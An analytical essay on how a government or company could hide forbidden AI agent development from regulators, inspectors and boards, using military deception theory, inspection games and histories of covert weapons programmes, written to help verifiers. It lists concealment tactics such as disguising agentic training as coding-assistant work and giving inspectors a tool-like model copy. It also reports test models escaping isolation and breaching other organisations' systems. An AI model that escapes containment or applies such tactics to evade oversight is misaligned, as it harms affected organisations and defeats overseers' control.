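# Denial and deception tactics that could mask covert AI agent development

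## What would be hidden, from whom, and what evidence exists

States and organisations can hide an activity through denial or deception. Denial keeps true information from observers, for instance by closing a site to visitors. Deception uses false or misleading information to make them believe something untrue, for instance that the site is a warehouse. Most of what experts know about either comes from weapons programmes and war, but a government or company could use the same methods to develop AI agents where a law, a treaty or its own internal rules forbade it. Here, a covert project means agent development that breaks such a rule and that its managers deliberately hide from people entitled to know about it.

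### Tools and agents

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out actions with little human direction. A programmer with a bug in her software can paste the faulty code into an AI tool, which suggests a correction for her to accept or reject. Or she can give an agent the whole project and tell it to make the tests pass. The agent changes the code, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again, perhaps for hours, and she looks at the result when it stops. The same underlying model may be able to do both jobs, which is a large part of why a ban on agents would be hard to check.

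A tool-only rule is a law or agreement that permits narrow or human-directed AI systems and forbids autonomous general agents. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of physicist Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, gives a fairly full sketch of what would stay legal. Aguirre sorts systems by autonomy, generality and capability. The legal systems would include a bot that bids in auctions, which is autonomous but narrow, a small language model, which is general but passive and weak, and AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go but can do nothing else. Systems with two of the properties would need careful management, and those that combine all three at a high level would be banned. An inspector would therefore need more than evidence that software acts on its own to show a violation.

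His test of a tool is meaningful human control, which means that people take a central part in what the system does and make the key decisions themselves. Where the system acts alone, its makers have to guarantee the limits on its actions with a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. He would also allow composites, in which several weaker components together make something general and capable, as long as people can monitor and control the whole. This is a sensible standard, but it mostly concerns how people work with a machine, and nobody can determine that by examining a chip or a building.

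### The proposals, and whether any is in force

The worry behind most proposals is loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, calls autonomous action the central threat and wants institutions and treaties to manage it, according to The Times of Israel's *‘We’re losing control’*. The main proposals differ a good deal in what they would limit:

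- *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) distinguishes levels of agency and argues that developers should stop short of full autonomy.
- *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) would measure how much agency a system has and set a legal ceiling on it, much as governments do for emissions.
- *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, would restrict research that materially advances AI toward superintelligence and leave work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, alone.
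- *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which states forbid training above a computing threshold, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and let existing systems go on running.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligence and pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, by the account in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

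Only the first two and Aguirre's essay are about agency itself. The others limit computing power, research or general capability, and would cover agents mostly because strong agents need strong models. The American bill comes closest to a rule on agents in one provision, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as prohibiting dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

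None of these proposals is in force. Both versions of the American bill are in committee, and a Trump administration executive order rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release. A United Nations conference on weapons agreed in November 2026 to spend two more years on a possible accord, but made no commitment to binding limits, as reported in Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The closest thing to a working tool-only rule is a private policy used by some open-source software projects, which accept contributions written with AI help but forbid fully autonomous agents to submit anything, as *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found. One such project is llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models. These policies don't limit what anyone may build.

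### What agent development needs, and the traces it leaves

Developing AI agents requires a capable base model, chips, training environments and tasks, researchers, and a way to test the result.

A base model is a large general model before its developer shapes it for a particular use. Training one from scratch takes thousands of chips, a great deal of power and a co-ordinated staff. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on the lessons of arms control, calls a large training run "a reasonably visible industrial event". But the run may already have happened. Several proposals would let companies keep and serve their existing models. A violator that lawfully held a good model could build on it, so obtaining the base model would leave no new trace.

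Chips leave the most solid evidence, in the form of customs records, payments, electricity use, waste heat and buildings. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, says that chips and data centres are the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint. But some of the work requires few chips. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett, which found that developers had needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents for about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 (an H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip). Scher considers a cluster of that size effectively undetectable. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project that meant to push the frontier would eventually need more chips and would be easier to find.

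Training environments are software in which agents practice tasks and are scored automatically, such as a copy of a software project with its tests or a mock office with files and email. In a process known as agentic training, the model acts in the environment, sees the result and acts again. These environments leave behind code, logs and invoices from whoever wrote the tasks, nearly all of it inside the developer's own systems. Much of this evidence would also look like ordinary work on a coding assistant, an AI system sold to help people write software.

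Researchers also leave traces, such as job offers, moves, papers that stop appearing, and above all the knowledge in their heads. Scher thinks thousands or tens of thousands of people are plausibly relevant to frontier development, a number a government could watch, though the estimates he draws on reach tens of millions if they include every software engineer. He also expects AI systems to take over much of the research, and copies of a model are far harder to find than a team of people.

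Testing is the input most likely to leave a trace outside the project, because a developer finds out whether an agent works by letting it act. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to MeriTalk, Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models got into other organisations' systems during tests. The victim of such an attack could notice it without knowing anything about the attacker's chips. A careful covert project might keep its agents away from the internet, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that a violator who uses a system only internally, for instance to speed up its own AI research, can delay the wider effects that outsiders would see.

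### Four observers

A verifier is whoever checks compliance. Four kinds matter here, and they see very different things.

Foreign intelligence services can gather evidence without the target's consent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists satellite and infrared images, energy use, customs data, financial reports and insiders as possible sources. It concludes that these methods can plausibly detect large installations and unusual flows of hardware and money, but are much less effective against software violations or a concerted effort at concealment. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) similarly finds that a state can make out the broad shape of another's computing and power infrastructure from outside, but has no reliable knowledge of what the computers are doing. *International Security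 Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) expects intelligence services to also consider who would want to cheat, then look at industrial sites that could become data centres and at possible front companies, which buy, hire or contract on behalf of a party they conceal.

A treaty inspector has access by agreement, usually to sites that the inspected state has declared. There she can count chips, read activity logs, examine code and interview staff. Such inspections have a long history. New START, the US-Russian nuclear arms treaty, provided for eighteen on-site inspections a year. It expired in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. Access may not show what the chips are for, though, since one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes, as Daley points out. Scher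 and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would probably be difficult to classify a chip's work from outward measures such as power consumption when a state is trying to mislead. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a strong formal precedent for inspecting undeclared sites. It lets inspectors go to any facility in a member state at short notice, with no right of refusal, but according to Scher no member has yet used the power.

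A national regulator can in principle use the law to demand documents, license models or search premises, but what it sees in practice depends on the powers the legislature and government have given it. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. This lets officials see finished models but very little of the research behind them. American nuclear power plants are regulated far more strictly, with full-time federal inspectors on site since 1978, and Scher suggests this as a model for high-risk AI companies. A regulator can do little to check a covert project run by its own government, which is partly why Scher would give search warrants to an international body.

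The developer's own board and safety staff are closest to the work. Directors see budgets, plans and the reports executives give them. Safety researchers see the models colleagues hand over for testing and hear some office talk. Both groups are entitled to far more information than an outsider could get, but they depend on the people they are supposed to check to provide it. Scher proposes requiring five or more employees from different divisions to sign statements that no restricted research is under way. Hiding such research would then require more people to lie, and any of them could later change their mind.

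### Signals and false alarms

Cover is a legitimate activity or institution that explains the visible signs of a hidden one. A company with a popular coding assistant already has excellent cover because it has honest reasons to buy chips, hire specialists and commission programming tasks. A verifier will therefore seldom find proof, but can find signals, which are observable traces that are more likely if a covert project exists than if it does not. A signal's likelihood ratio is how many times more likely it is when there is a covert project than when there is none. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that a test flags.

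Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator monitors 1,000 AI firms, 10 of which hide agent projects, and flags any firm that uses far more computing than its declared products explain. If this signal appears in 60% of the firms hiding projects and 6% of the others, its likelihood ratio is 10. The regulator would flag 6 firms that are hiding projects and about 59 that are not, so a flagged firm would have roughly a 9% chance of hiding one. If the firm also showed a second, independent signal with the same likelihood ratio, that chance would rise to about 50%. But the signals may not be independent. Power use, hiring and chip purchases all rise together when a firm prepares a large, legitimate product, and in that case seeing all three gives the regulator little more evidence than seeing one.

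Arms negotiators have long faced this problem. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept, not technical results. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

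### The state of the evidence

Nobody has publicly confirmed a covert agent programme. The simplest explanation is that no general rule forbids agents, so companies develop and sell them openly and have little to hide. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore almost no evidence of what would happen under a ban. Even then, outsiders could not tell a well-hidden project from no project.

Analysts fall back on evidence from older secret programmes, mostly nuclear ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), Mauricio Baker's review of that history, finds no known major failure in the mature verification systems, such as those for the START treaties, which detected the few known attempts at serious violation. Earlier International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although in every case others discovered the weapons programme,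 or its government abandoned it, before it produced a weapon. This record is encouraging, but the secret programmes we know about are largely those that failed to stay secret, so no one can calculate how often concealment works.

The same bias affects judgments about how secrets are exposed. The US National Academies call human intelligence the surest way to locate a hidden nuclear stockpile. They mention the technician Mordechai Vanunu, who described Israel's undeclared weapons work; high-level defectors from Iraq and North Korea; and the people who gave the Soviet Union the outlines of the Manhattan Project. All of these leaks eventually became public, but an intelligence service that has broken a rival's codes has every reason to keep that secret. Insiders may therefore look somewhat more important in the published record than they were.

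The other kinds of evidence also have weaknesses. Deception theory can explain why a particular lie would work on a particular observer, but not how often anyone will try it. Trade and court records about AI chips are concrete and recent, but they mostly concern buyers evading export controls, with no apparent link to agent projects, and they cover only people who got caught. In experiments, researchers can measure directly what a model learns or what a detector misses, but usually at small scale and with a colleague playing the evader, who may be much less resourceful than a state. Estimates of hidden chips or of the time a violator would need depend heavily on their assumptions. Proposals for verification are largely untested. Wasil and colleagues drew their ten methods from published work and informal interviews with experts, and they call for exercises in which one side works out how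 to hide a training run and the other how to catch it.

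## What deception theory predicts

Most of the theory of deception comes from people who studied surprise attacks. Barton Whaley, an American political scientist, collected cases from twentieth-century wars and sorted the tricks in them into six forms, three that hide something real and three that show something false. Bell and Whaley claim in their book that a few basic categories cover deception in all human activity. If they are right, the scheme should also apply to AI. The AI examples below are hypothetical.

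### The six forms

US Marine Corps major John LeHockey explained the scheme in *Are We Deceiving Anyone* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1989), and most of the military examples here are his.

Masking makes the real thing invisible or blends it into its surroundings. On the Eastern Front in the Second World War, entire Soviet regiments hid with their artillery and tanks in fields that looked deserted. *Maskirovka* (Beaumont, 1982) reports that German patrols often passed through the Soviet lines without noticing anything. A small group could similarly hide AI agent development by training agents on a few chips inside a large data centre, so that nothing changes outside the building. The regiments revealed themselves when they opened fire, and an agent project would risk exposure once its agents acted on other people's systems. Before that, colleagues who share the cluster and can see its job records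 would be the most likely to notice.

Repackaging disguises the real thing as something else. In the First World War, "mystery ships" looked like harmless merchant vessels. Their crews let submarines torpedo them, then uncovered their guns when the submarines surfaced. An AI developer could describe agentic training as work on its coding assistant. A verifier would then have to look for evidence that doesn't fit a coding assistant, such as training tasks unrelated to software or a strong model that never reaches customers.

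Dazzling lets observers see that something is there but confuses them about what it is. Anyone who intercepts a coded message knows that it is coded, and enough meaningless traffic can overwhelm the people who have to sort it. A company could do the same by answering a regulator's request with millions of pages of logs from hundreds of models with similar names. The regulator's best defence is to pick a few records itself and ask the company to explain them. Honest companies also keep messy records, though, so disorder alone is weak evidence of deception.

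Mimicking means making one thing imitate another. In 1914 General Otto von Emmich attacked the Belgian fortress of Liège with about 20,000 men from five different army corps. Belgian intelligence learned the men's corps from prisoners, concluded that it faced all five corps, or 150,000 men, and withdrew its infantry screen. This account does not make clear that Emmich planned the effect. In a clearer case, from the Vietnam War, American F-4 fighters imitated the electronic signature of slower F-105s on a bombing mission and, in 12 minutes, shot down seven of the MiGs that came to intercept them. An AI developer could give inspectors a version of a model that behaves like a passive tool and keep the agent for itself. Inspectors would have a better chance of catching this if they tested the copy that the company's own staff use.

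Inventing means presenting something fictitious as real. Before the Normandy landings the Allies gave General George Patton a fictitious army opposite the Pas de Calais, with fake loading docks and radio traffic. In Operation Scherhorn, which began in August 1944, Soviet intelligence used a captured German lieutenant-colonel to persuade the German high command that 2,500 German soldiers were fighting their way back through Soviet territory. The Germans dropped supplies, agents and radio operators to this imaginary force for months, and Beaumont notes that their attempts to verify its existence always fell just short of certainty. A covert AI project might invent a customer or a medical research programme to account for its computing. An inspector could test such a story by telephoning the customer or asking to see the programme's results.

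Decoying draws attention elsewhere. According to the US Army's 1988 manual on battlefield deception, eight British Mosquito aircraft drew off 203 German fighters in August 1943 while the main force bombed the rocket research station at Peenemünde. An AI company could steer inspectors towards a conspicuous but lawful project, or let them find a minor violation. This works only if the company can influence where inspectors look, so choosing sites at random removes most of the benefit.

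Whaley also hypothesized that masking is the most effective way to hide something, followed by repackaging, with dazzling as a last resort. He ranked mimicking as the best way to show something false, followed by inventing and then decoying. His ranking suggests how a covert project's deception would change as the project grew. A few researchers with a few chips can rely on masking. Thousands of chips are too conspicuous to mask, so their owner would have to admit that they exist and lie about their purpose.

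### What the observer already believes

The best lie depends on what the target already believes. Magruder's principle holds that it is generally easier to get someone to keep a belief than to change it. It is named after the Confederate general John Magruder, who in 1862 marched a small force around at Yorktown to make it look larger to a Union commander who already thought he was outnumbered. The Army manual's main example is the Normandy deception. Hitler and almost all his senior advisers expected the invasion at the Pas de Calais. The Allies knew this from reading German messages, so they arranged evidence that supported that expectation.

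An observer can also come to hold the belief a deceiver needs because the deceiver has long been honest. In the summer of 1968 the Soviet Union announced military exercises in Eastern Europe to explain the troop movements before its invasion of Czechoslovakia. Many American analysts accepted the announcements. Even after the invasion, some analysts wrote about the exercises as though they had taken place. *Deception*, a 1972 seminar paper by Davis and Grabo, two American specialists in warning of attack, explains that Moscow had announced such exercises for years and that every announcement had been true. Davis and Grabo conclude that a deceiver needs credibility first and so cannot lie all the time.

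Deception theory suggests that a covert project under a tool-only rule would choose the most ordinary explanation available for its activity. A regulator who has approved a company's coding assistant will see each new chip purchase as consistent with that product. A company that has filed accurate reports for years is also in the best position to file a false one. Its record is still evidence that it is honest, and a regulator who ignored it would waste inspections on good companies. But a good record shouldn't exempt any company from inspection.

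The principle can also work against innocent parties, because an intelligence service convinced that a rival government is cheating can fit almost any new data centre into that belief. One remedy for both errors is for analysts to write down beforehand what they would expect to see if they were wrong. Davis and Grabo doubted that formal methods or computers would help as much as teaching analysts about past cases. They thought the average American analyst "almost totally unprepared" for an enemy's deception, and found that the Pentagon Library's catalogue had no entry under "warning" or "deception". AI verifiers would have even fewer cases to learn from, at least in their own field.

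### Maskirovka and the many channels

The Russian term *maskirovka* covers camouflage, secrecy, decoys and false information. *A Little Masquerade* (Maier, 2016), a US Army study, describes its central theme as a believable falsehood that conceals the truth. Russian commanders control it centrally and use it at every level, from the individual unit to national strategy. They may also deceive their own forces and the public, while American doctrine directs military deception only at enemy forces. Beaumont lists the Soviet tenets as naturalness, variety and unceasingness, meaning that what the enemy sees should look ordinary, the methods should change, and the effort should never stop.

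The Soviet deployment of nuclear missiles to Cuba in 1962 combined most of Whaley's forms. Hansen (2002), in *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis*, describes the operation from declassified American, Russian and Cuban accounts. At first the General Staff assigned only five officers to plan it, who wrote the plans by hand, and couriers carried every message. The operation was named Anadyr, after a river in the Russian far north, and many units received skis and fleece-lined parkas. Workers loaded the missiles in darkness and stored the most revealing equipment below deck, with tractors and harvesters on top. The ships declared false cargoes, Radio Moscow said the Soviet Union was sending machine tools, wheat and farm machinery, and specialists travelled as agricultural experts.

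Planners also leaked accurate reports of the deployment to Cuban exile groups in Miami. The CIA did not consider these groups credible and discounted the reports. Caddell, in a primer for the US Army War College, distinguishes fabrication, which uses false information, from manipulation, which arranges true facts so that they mislead. The Miami leaks were manipulation. An AI company could similarly leak a true account of its agent project to the public through a source known for wild claims. Checking specific claims even when their source is poor would help guard against this.

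The Cuban operation shows how much work it takes to keep a story consistent. Satellite photographs, radio messages, shipping records and travellers' reports are all channels, routes by which information reaches the observer. The tractors on deck had to match the cargo declarations, the broadcasts and the passengers' stated jobs, but many of these matched poorly. The supposed farm specialists knew nothing about farming and had to get lessons from the few real ones on board. Captains whose ships broke down were to say they were exporting cars, although the Soviet Union was not known as a car exporter. Hundreds of young Russians appeared in Havana in checked shirts and cheap trousers, and talkative Cubans gave clues to American eavesdroppers. Even so, by late October about 41,900 Soviet personnel were in Cuba, four times the American estimate. An American U-2 spy plane finally photographed the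 missile sites on 14 October.

A covert AI project would also have to keep several channels of evidence consistent with its cover story. If the cover is a coding assistant, the company's chip purchases, power use, hiring, training tasks, published papers and product releases, and what its employees say about their work, must all fit a coding assistant of the claimed size. Each additional channel gives the verifier another chance to find a mismatch, and several weak mismatches together may be better evidence than one strong one.

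Deceivers cannot change some features of what they are hiding. In 1941 the Soviets disguised Moscow against German bombers by altering building facades and the apparent routes of streets. Beaumont recounts that the Germans saw through the disguise because the Soviets could not change the city's basic layout or the river. Decoy fires and dummy aircraft worked better.

LeHockey points out that dummy radio traffic is useless on a frequency the enemy cannot hear. So a deceiver will concentrate on the channels he knows the verifier monitors, and a verifier gains from using channels the deceiver doesn't expect. The deceiver also needs feedback on whether the lie is working. The Allies got this in 1944 from decoded German messages. A company could get it by seeing a regulator's draft findings or hearing from friendly officials which questions remain open.

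Two features of maskirovka make a verifier's job harder than the theory of surprise suggests. The first is deceiving one's own side. A Soviet general in Cuba had to ask why his troops had winter clothing. In a company, engineers who sincerely believe they are improving a coding assistant would pass any interview, and the signed statements that Scher proposes would catch only employees who knew the truth. The second is the shift that Maier traces in Russian practice since the Second World War, from achieving surprise towards creating ambiguity. If a treaty's members can punish a violator only when they agree that he has cheated, he may not need anyone to believe his story, only enough doubt to prevent agreement. Whaley ranked dazzling as a last resort for hiding things, but a government in that position might choose it first.

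### How often deception has worked

Whaley tried to measure all this. His study covered 168 battles in 17 wars between 1914 and 1968. An editor's summary printed with Davis and Grabo's paper gives the main results:

| | 50 battles with intense surprise | 50 battles without initial surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker far exceeded his objectives | 17 | 1 |
| Attacker lost | 1 | 30 |

Whaley also found that deception was the main cause of, or a significant factor in, 82% of the strategic surprises attackers achieved and 57% of the tactical ones. Passive security, or simply keeping quiet, could explain only 4 of 61 strategic surprises and at most 7 of 54 tactical ones. He concluded that planning a deception makes surprise eight times more likely.

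These figures suggest that a large secret operation rarely succeeds through denial alone. For AI, that would mean looking for false explanations as well as missing information. But the data have problems. The 82% is the share of surprises that involved deception, not the share of deceptions that achieved surprise. An attacker whose trick failed may have called off the attack, leaving no battle to count. Good commanders probably plan deceptions more often and also win more often for other reasons. And whoever judged whether each surprise had been "intense" already knew the result.

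A later analysis of 93 cases by Sherwin and Whaley, which LeHockey cites, put the chance of victory at 93% with surprise and 50% without it. The earlier set showed a much larger gap in the same direction, with attackers who lacked surprise avoiding defeat in only 20 of 50 battles. Both sets support the claim that surprise helps, but the estimates vary too much between two collections by the same scholar to show precisely how much.

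Duration is also a basic weakness in the comparison with AI. An attacking army needs to fool the enemy for a few hours or weeks, whereas a covert agent project might need to fool a verifier for years, while employees leave, auditors change and rivals look harder. We can learn very little from Whaley's figures about deceptions that last that long.

### A simple inspection game

The theory so far concerns how a lie works. Game theory can help with whether a violator would try one, and how often a verifier must inspect to discourage him. Suppose a developer can obey the rule and get 0, or break it. If nobody detects the violation he gains 1, and if he is caught he loses 9. Let p be the probability that he is caught. His expected gain from cheating is

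(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p.

This is zero when p is 0.1, so a probability of 0.1 or more deters him.

If inspectors visit on a share f of occasions, and an inspection detects a violation with probability d, the chance of catching a violation is p = f × d. To keep p at 0.1 when d is 0.9, they need to inspect on 0.1 / 0.9, or about 11%, of occasions. If the developer gets better at hiding violations and d falls to 0.3, they need to inspect on 0.1 / 0.3, or about 33%, of occasions. They have to inspect three times as often even if the developer never commits a violation.

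The required share also depends heavily on how much the violator gains by cheating. The last column below assumes a gain of 10 instead of 1, which might be the case if he expects a decisive lead in AI. The probability of catching him must then be at least 10/19, or about 53%.

| Detection rate per inspection | Share of occasions to inspect, gain of 1 | Share of occasions to inspect, gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|
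| 0.9 | 11% | 58% |
| 0.6 | 17% | 88% |
| 0.3 | 33% | impossible |
| 0.1 | 100% | impossible |

In the impossible cases, even inspecting on every occasion would not deter him. Inspecting twice on each occasion would raise a detection rate of 0.3 to 0.51 if the two visits were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because a cover story that satisfied the first inspector would tend to satisfy the second unless she looked at different evidence.

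Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation published an early model of this game in 1962, for an inspector with a limited number of visits. In a simple version, the inspector has one visit to use over two periods, and the violator can cheat at most once. He gains one point if he gets away with it and loses one if caught. If she visits in the first period, he sees this and can cheat safely in the second. She should therefore visit in the first period with a probability of only one third, and otherwise save the visit for the second. Even when she plays optimally, his expected gain is a third of a point. Any visible limit on inspections, such as an annual quota, creates this problem.

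Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that the inspector does better if she can commit to a strategy and announce it. The figures of 11% and 33% assume such a commitment. Without it, she will be tempted to save money whenever she expects compliance, and the violator will be tempted to cheat whenever he expects her to save money. George Tsebelis concluded in 1990 that, without commitment, heavier penalties lead to fewer inspections but don't change the rate of violation, which depends on the inspector's own costs and how well she detects. If an inspection costs her 1 and a detected violation saves her 20, a detection rate of 0.9 gives a violation rate of 1 / (0.9 × 20), or about 6%, and a detection rate of 0.3 gives about 17%. Critics have questioned how well real police and criminals fit the model, but it shows why a verification agency needs a guaranteed budget. The usual survey is the chapter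 on inspection games by Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir in the *Handbook of Game Theory* (2002), which also covers tests that sometimes give false positives.

The simple calculation leaves out false alarms. Suppose there are 100 honest sites and inspectors wrongly accuse 5% of those they visit. Raising inspections from 11% to 33% of sites per round would raise false accusations from about one to more than three every two rounds. Every inspection of an honest company also exposes some of its trade secrets.

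In practice, concealment also reduces the developer's payoff, which the model leaves out. If hiding the work lowers his payoff by 0.4 whether or not he is caught, his expected gain falls to 0.6 − 10p, and a 6% chance of being caught is enough to deter him. With a detection rate of 0.3, inspectors would then need to visit on 20% of occasions instead of 33%. A verifier can therefore deter cheating by making concealment more burdensome, even if she doesn't catch more of it.

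The largest omissions are probably political. Someone has to impose the loss of 9, and a powerful state may doubt that anyone would. Neither side knows the true detection rate, because nobody counts the violations that inspectors miss. An overconfident violator may cheat even when the true rate should deter him, and a verifier who overrates her methods will inspect too little.

### Silence and false papers

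Scientific publications are one of the easiest channels to monitor. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, then an air force lieutenant, visited a university library in Voronezh. Two years earlier he had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, and he wanted to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found nothing on fission in the American journals, and the leading nuclear physicists seemed to have stopped publishing. He inferred that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme.

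Flyorov was right. American physicists had begun to hold back papers on fission in 1940 to keep them from Germany. The denial worked, but the missing papers became a signal because the field had recently been so open and active. The wartime move of many physicists to radar could have explained a drop in papers, but hardly the disappearance of the whole subject. It is hard to say how much Flyorov's letter mattered, because Soviet spies had already reported on British plans for a uranium bomb in 1941.

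A covert project could try to avoid such a gap by continuing to publish, with papers designed to mislead. States have planted false technical information before. Ahead of the German invasion of 1941, Soviet intelligence fed the Germans maps that misrepresented road conditions. In Operation Shocker, which began in 1959 and lasted more than two decades, the FBI and the US Army used a sergeant, Joseph Cassidy, as a double agent. He gave Soviet intelligence thousands of pages of mostly genuine documents, along with false claims that American scientists had succeeded with a nerve agent they had failed to make usable. The Americans hoped that the Soviets would waste money on it. In *Cassidy's Run* (2000), David Wise raised the possibility that the deception had instead helped Soviet chemists towards new weapons, though nobody has established that it did.

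Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, described a related case in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2000. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, but by Garthoff's account, American intelligence used double agents to suggest to Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then greatly expanded its own secret programme. The disinformation may have contributed to that expansion, but the causal link is unproven and Soviet leaders had other motives. Many of them already suspected that the American renunciation was a trick, so the case fits Magruder's principle.

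An enemy can believe a deception and still not respond as the deceiver intended. Dudley Clarke, who ran British deception from Cairo in the Second World War, once convinced the Italians in Abyssinia that an attack was coming from the south, hoping they would move troops there. Instead, they withdrew from the south and reinforced the north, where the British planned to attack. Afterwards Clarke's staff always asked generals what they wanted the enemy to do rather than what they wanted him to think. A government that exaggerated its secret progress on AI agents to discourage a rival might similarly persuade the rival to start a covert project of its own.

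False papers would be harder to sustain in AI than in chemical weapons research, because other researchers can often run the code or repeat a small experiment in days. Publishing true but minor papers is safer for a deceiver, because the researchers stay visible without making false claims. To detect this, a reader would have to notice that a strong team's work had become unexpectedly minor.

Silence about AI research has become ordinary. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to delay for six months the generative AI papers it considered strategic, and to require more internal approval before publication. *The Information* reported later that year that Meta had tightened its review of papers from its main research laboratory. Both companies have commercial reasons for these restrictions that are unrelated to hiding agents from a regulator.

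Invented numbers can illustrate the effect on a verifier. Suppose that in an open field, 5% of innocent laboratories and 50% of those with a covert project go quiet about agent training in a given year. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of a covert project. Under the newer habits, perhaps 60% of innocent laboratories and 75% of those with a covert project are quiet. The ratio falls to 1.25, so a verifier can infer almost nothing from silence.

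Some kinds of silence may still be informative. A six-month embargo should produce late papers, so work that never appears is more suspicious than work that is delayed. A commercial rule should affect a whole company about equally, so it doesn't explain why a few named researchers vanish from conferences, or why a university group with no product to protect stops publishing. This is closer to what Flyorov noticed, which was that particular people were missing as well as a subject. But a verifier can see such a change only if she has a record of who was publishing on what before the rule came in.

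## Case histories of civilian institutions used as cover

A programme with hundreds of scientists, large buildings and imported equipment needs a public reason to exist. Governments have often provided one by placing the work in a civilian institution or using the institution's name. The Soviet Union, Iraq, Iran and the United States all did this. Historians can describe these cases because outsiders eventually saw through the covers.

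### Biopreparat

Biopreparat was a Soviet network of institutes and factories that secretly developed biological weapons while appearing to develop medicines and vaccines. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that a top-secret decree ordered its creation in 1971, a year before the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts nearly 50 institutes and plants that worked on weapons under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. The Ministry of Defence had five more facilities.

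The cover was plausible because vaccine makers also need microbiologists, collections of dangerous bacteria, sealed laboratories and fermenters (tanks for growing microbes). A second decree, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry, which gave the country a legitimate reason to expand all of these. Even senior recruits believed the cover story. That year the Ministry of Defence offered the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik his own laboratory, with an unlimited budget and 400 researchers, supposedly to help Soviet microbiology compete with the West. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), he understood the laboratory's real purpose only after it was running.

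The 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, which followed a release of spores from an army plant, was the hardest event for Soviet officials to explain away. They blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. After the Soviet collapse, an American team mapped the victims and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. The army ran this plant, but after the outbreak the authorities moved production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where the nominally civilian Biopreparat had a factory.

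The civilian cover held for about 16 years, until Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989. According to CounterVortex's *Biopreparat*, he described a programme ten times bigger than Western experts had thought. In 1991 British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites, where they found freshly cleaned laboratories and officials who denied everything. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, helped host them. He recalled in his memoir that the visitors noticed what looked like blast marks in a steel test chamber, and that their hosts blamed workmen with hammers. Alibek left for the United States in 1992, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme the same year.

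Nearly everything outsiders know about Biopreparat comes from people who worked there. Zilinskas notes that the official documents are still secret and that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn how the leadership made its decisions. As a result, outsiders know much more about what the laboratories did than about who wanted the work done and why.

### Al Hakam

Iraq built Al Hakam, southwest of Baghdad, to produce anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its biological weapons and admit inspectors from a special commission, UNSCOM. Iraq told the inspectors that Al Hakam made single-cell protein, which is yeast grown and dried as animal feed. It later added a biological pesticide and a fertiliser to the plant's stated products. The fullest account is the *Compendium* compiled by UNMOVIC, the UN inspectorate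 that succeeded UNSCOM.

A feed factory needs fermenters, dryers and microbiologists, so the cover story explained most of the equipment. Iraq also had genuine research reports from a feed project it had run in the early 1980s. The factory did make its declared products. In 1993 it turned brewery waste into almost 10 tonnes of feed, and it produced 40 to 50 tonnes of pesticide a year. The samples Iraq showed the inspectors were professionally made, according to the Middle East Policy Council.

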